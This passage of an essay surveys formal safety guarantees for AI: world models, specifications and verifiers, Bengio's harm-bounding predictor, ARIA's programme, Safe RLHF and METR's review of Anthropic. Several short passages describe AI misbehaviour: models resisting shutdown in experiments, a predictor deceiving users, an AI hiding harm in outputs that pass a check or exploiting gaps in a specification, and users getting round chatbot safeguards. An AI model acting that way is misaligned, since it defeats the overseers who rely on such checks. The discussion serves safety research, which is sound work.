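### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the best-known proposal. An AI system would come with a quantitative guarantee made from three parts:

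- A world model describes mathematically what the AI's outputs would cause.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows, by a proof or a bound on the chance of failure, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

For the fan, the world model would be equations for the room's temperature, and the specification might be that the room reaches 27 °C on fewer than one day in a thousand. The verifier would check whether a policy meets that specification under those equations. Earlier theorems about learned controllers had the same parts in some form. Dalrymple and colleagues want all three parts for systems that write software, diagnose patients or do housework.

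*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades each part of a safety guarantee, including the world model and the verifier, on a scale. A world model at level 1 is a black-box simulator learned from data, like DeepThermal's simulated power plant. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects, and at level 4 somebody has proved that the model is consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. Automated searches for failures are in the middle of that range, and strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can report how much of the space of possible situations it has covered so far.

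The case for this effort is that tests can miss serious faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory more than guarantees. Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that structural models give engineers estimates of how a bridge will behave.

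Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made a stronger claim in 2023, in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches human experts at any task.) They would start with the hardware, giving each sensor, memory chip and processor a proof, grounded in physics, that it meets its specification and reveals tampering. Proofs about larger systems would build on these. Auto GCAS and Waymo's cars show that engineers can make a dangerous machine much safer without such proofs. But neither is more capable than the people who oversee it, so they don't refute the claim that controllable AGI requires proofs.

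### Bounding the chance of harm

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. LawZero plans to build an AI that estimates how likely an action is to cause harm, and to block the action if the estimate is too high.

The estimate may be wrong. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and co-authors address this by relying on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible given the data. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, and under them an action's chance of harm is 0.1%, 2% and 40%, respectively. The weighted average is 2.8%. A rule that considers every theory with a probability of at least 5% uses the 40% figure instead and blocks the action. SafeOpt's lower confidence bound is cautious in the same way, and with either method, too much caution leaves no action permitted.

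A capable predictor might also deceive its users. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a design meant to make this unlikely:

1. Convert the training text into statements, and record most of them as "somebody claimed X" instead of "X". The predictor then learns to explain what people say, including their goals, without adopting it.
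2. Train the predictor to estimate how probable each statement is given the data, and never reward it for what its predictions bring about in the world.
3. Before releasing an answer, ask the predictor how likely harm is with the answer and without it. Withhold the answer if it raises the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold α.

If the predicted chance of harm is 0.1% when the system does not answer and 1% when it does, answering raises the odds of harm about tenfold and the log-odds by 2.3. With α = 1, the system does not answer.

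Under the theorem's assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind this filter. To cause a disaster, the predictor would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way. Few of the predictors that training could produce would err this way, and nothing in the training rewards it.

The probability that a predictor makes enough errors to be dangerous depends on whether those errors share a cause. Suppose a dangerous predictor had to mislead on 50 questions. If each error arose independently with a chance of one in ten, the chance of all 50 would be 10⁻⁵⁰, but if one fault in training could cause them all, the chance might be one in ten. Mobileye's case for three separate sensor systems similarly depends on independence. Bengio and colleagues argue that training would favour dangerous patterns only by accident, which is plausible,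 but nobody has yet measured this on a full-scale system.

The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents built on top of the predictor. The paper gives requirements for step 1 but no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and says the team has proposed experiments to test them.

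### Where the two programmes stand

LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. In late November, LawZero still said it expected to provide guardrails for other AI systems. There is no installed system to assess under the adoption test.

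A plan by ARIA, the British government's research agency, would have tested guarantees on the kinds of system this history covers. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched, was meant to build a "gatekeeper" AI and use it in energy networks, clinical trials and telecoms, according to the project list in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses.

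ARIA then changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million contract for machine-learning research before choosing a winner. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that many of the capabilities the research was meant to develop would soon arrive in ordinary frontier models. ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat service, but says fast progress disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann (2026), in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI*, adds that a timely international agreement to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely.

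ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now mainly funds mathematical tools and computer security. In early December 2026, its programme page listed eight security projects worth £22 million in total, on problems ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The first-phase projects on physical systems continue. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and is building tools with industrial partners. The programme ends in late 2027.

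ARIA stopped before anyone had tried guarantees for a power grid at scale, and gave the pace of AI as its reason, so none of this shows that such guarantees are impossible. Software is an easier place to start, because a program runs among other programs whose rules people can write down exactly. It also has a precedent in HACMS, an earlier American defence programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

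### The pessimistic argument

A sceptic could draw the following lesson from control engineering:

1. Guarantees worked only where engineers knew the physics, could measure the limits and had a fallback.
2. Frontier AI lacks all of these.
3. Guarantees will therefore not carry the safety of frontier AI.

The historical premise is weaker than it looks because it rests almost entirely on one rocket, NASA's Space Launch System. The buildings in the Trane trials met the same conditions, yet nobody used a guarantee there, so the conditions may be necessary but are not sufficient.

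Advocates of guarantees can also point out that the cheaper protection most operators relied on, such as interlocks and live tests, works less well against rare catastrophes. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one conversation in ten million leads to a disaster, a company would need 30 million conversations without one, and any failure during that test would be a real disaster. Higher stakes could therefore create a demand for proof that never arose for video apps and cooling plants.

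Requiring strong evidence of safety from frontier AI developers may not lead them to use formal learning guarantees. Aviation regulators have required strong evidence for decades, and manufacturers have mostly supplied it without a theorem about learning.

### How much of the world a proof must cover

Dickson's main objection is that a proof about symbols doesn't rule out harm in the physical world. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022 the state of the art was a simulation of one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing, since a multi-year project at Google had mapped about a millionth of one brain.

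*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be rough and still be sound. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 °C doesn't predict the exact temperature, but it is enough to prove that a material with a melting point of 60 °C won't melt. Some useful specifications also require no model of biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list, which would stop smallpox but not a dangerous virus missing from the list.

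Control engineers know that a rough model can make a system too cautious. A filter that assumes weak brakes is sound, but it makes the robot crawl. When the model includes people, the caution can become absurd. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model allow for a whole set of human behaviours and that the specification hold for each one. Suppose a chatbot explains which cleaning products give off chlorine when mixed. The guarantee covers a reader who wants to poison somebody only if the set includes that reader, and then the chatbot can pass the check only by not answering. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic called the claim that useful sound models are feasible "risible".

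Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This doesn't quite answer Dickson, because a plan needs only one route that works, while a guarantee has to cover every route to harm. People might also be unable to audit the AI's model. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate prediction alone does not establish that a world model is safe to use, because errors can also enter through memory, planning, execution or later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned models that have a measured error and that a verifier can analyse, but this is still a research agenda.

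A guarantee can include the model's error rate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is 99% over 100 steps and 37% over 10,000. ε plays the same role as SafeOpt's constant B, and it would be at least as hard to justify for an AI operating freely on the internet. One remedy is to certify the system for a short period and shut it down unless the verifier renews the certificate.

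Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, has objected that Dickson criticises the 2024 proposal for promising zero failures, when its specifications can allow a stated probability of harm. The objection is correct, so the dispute becomes whether anyone can defend the stated probability.

### Writing down what counts as harm

Specifying the limits for a cooling plant was hard, and defining harmful advice for a general assistant would be harder. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that easy substitutes for it fail when a capable system optimises against them. The highest specification on their scale encodes everything people might want in every context, and nobody knows how to write it.

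Defenders of formal guarantees reply that most approaches to AI safety have to formalise some goal, so the problem isn't specific to guarantees. This is only partly convincing, because developers can train on a rough goal, watch what happens and correct it, whereas an omission from a proof's specification remains until somebody notices it.

A better reply is that many useful jobs have narrow specifications. For example, when an AI translates a program into another language, the new program must behave like the old one and lack certain security flaws. Engineers can also write a specification for a whole system when they can't write one for each part. They can define a collision, for instance, even though nobody can write down exactly what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image.

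How much this achieves depends on how much work is of this kind. A critic in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what share of economically valuable work AI could do under formal checks. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that verified software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, companies would keep using general models, the ones that worry people most, for the rest of the work.

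### Stopping, and checking from outside

Frontier AI has a fallback in many uses. A chatbot can decline to answer, and a programming agent can usually stop without hurting anyone, which a walking robot can't do. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a variant of Simplex that uses such a fallback. The verifier only has to prove that a trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next couple of steps, not that the advanced controller will always be safe.

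Stopping an AI agent works as a safeguard if its mistakes are reversible. But stopping an agent doesn't recover a password it has already sent to a stranger, and an AI that runs a power grid needs a fallback that can run the grid. The model might also resist, as language models did in shutdown experiments cited by Bengio and colleagues. Interlocks on boilers and gas turbines never had to withstand resistance from the machines they protect. For frontier AI, the stop mechanism has to be out of the model's reach, so a safety argument must include computer security. ARIA's work on containing AI agents is relevant to this.

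Declining to answer also lets a system stay safe despite an impossibility result. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and prove that no system can be safe, trusted to be safe, and at least as capable as people on every task. In a simplified version of the argument, someone asks the system whether it will refrain from answering "yes" to this very question. Answering "yes" would be a false claim, so a safe system never does. A person who trusts the system can therefore work out that the correct answer is "yes". The system can stay safe by declining to answer, but it then falls short of people on that question.

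Hatfield-Dodds objects that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for formal tools. The 2024 proposal avoids much of this difficulty, because a verifier can check what the model produces without analyzing how the model produced it. A few hundred lines of code can check a proof, even though finding it may take enormous ingenuity. The history of control systems supports this reply, since checks separate from the learner have the best record of adoption there.

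Hatfield-Dodds's second objection, which is harder to meet, is that somebody must still show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort analysing threats directly. A separate check catches only the effects that its model represents. Critics of the proposal have pointed out that a clever AI could therefore hide a harmful effect in an output that passes the check.

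### What cheap proofs change

Proving things became much easier in 2026. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, an analysis problem open since 1991. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, followed a day later, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. ARIA wants to apply this ability to software. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes projects run in eight-week sprints so that teams can raise their ambitions as the models improve.

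However easy a proof is to produce, it is worthless if it proves the wrong statement. Suppose an engineer asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so the checker will accept the proof. The engineer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A proof must cover every case the program could face, which is why Dalrymple says a proof checker is much harder for an AI to game than a set of tests. But the AI can still exploit a gap in the specification. Ammann concludes that as proving scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people must then audit carefully.

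In control engineering, the usual obstacle was unmeasured constants, such as how hard the car in front can brake, rather than a shortage of proofs. Better provers can't supply those measurements. They could help more with barrier functions and similar certificates, which are hard to find for complicated machines but much easier to check. Ammann's programme plans to use AI to search for such certificates in the form of neural networks. Better provers might also have helped NASA's engineers, who knew no proof technique for one term of their rocket's controller.

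Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs long before it helped with models of the physical world. AI now helps with proofs, and ARIA is trying to have people and AI write models and specifications together. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI could look for cases on which two candidate specifications disagree. For the fan, it might show the owner a day that meets a limit on the long-run average but breaks a limit on every minute, though the owner would still have to decide which limit is right.

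Even perfect software would not prevent failures in the rest of the machine. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. If verification removed all of the software risk, the failure rate would fall from 50% to about 40%.

### Methods that have already crossed over

Amazon sells a small working version of a formal check around a language model. Its Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025, work like this:

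1. A customer uploads a document, such as a company's rules on parental leave.
2. A language model turns the document into logical rules, which the customer reviews.
3. When a chatbot answers an employee's question, a language model translates the answer into the same logic.
4. A solver, a program that does exact logical reasoning, determines whether the answer agrees with the rules.

Amazon advertises an accuracy of up to 99%. At that rate, a service that checks 100,000 answers a day would get about 1,000 wrong. The solver's reasoning is exact, so the errors presumably come mostly from translation. The check also can't detect an out-of-date document or a wrong starting date from the employee. The check is a run-time filter on statements, with a narrow specification and an output that the customer can withhold. It fits the replies to the pessimistic argument well, but it doesn't address catastrophic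 risks.

*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Josef Dai, Xuehai Pan and colleagues at Peking University, draws more directly on safe-learning theory. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Dai and colleagues had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They then treated training as a constrained Markov decision process, with helpfulness as the reward and a limit on predicted harm, and adjusted a multiplier as DeepThermal does.

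Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%, and the answers also became more helpful. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, was small and had little safety training, so a large improvement was easier to achieve than it would be with a modern product. Adding the two scores with a fixed weight worked less well, as it had with the simulated robots.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost below zero but settled for a limit on the expected cost, which can be met even when some answers are harmful. If 90 answers score −1 and ten harmful ones score +8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. The cost is also a learned model's estimate of human judgements, so even a constraint that held exactly would not guarantee a limit on actual harm.

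No major developer appears to have said that it trains its released models this way. Meta's Llama 2, released a few months before *Safe RLHF* appeared, also used separate scores for safety and helpfulness. It combined them by a fixed rule, using the safety score when a prompt looked risky or an answer scored badly on safety, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A widely used model therefore separated the two goals without the constrained algorithm, and it came out too early for *Safe RLHF* to have been the source.

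### What developers' safety arguments rest on

In October 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. (A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend.) METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and after seeing examples withheld from the public version, it thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

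These grounds are all empirical. The Swiss accelerator team relied on a similar argument when it trained its learner on a very weak beam, and that argument holds only while the power stays low. AI developers keep making their models more powerful, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.
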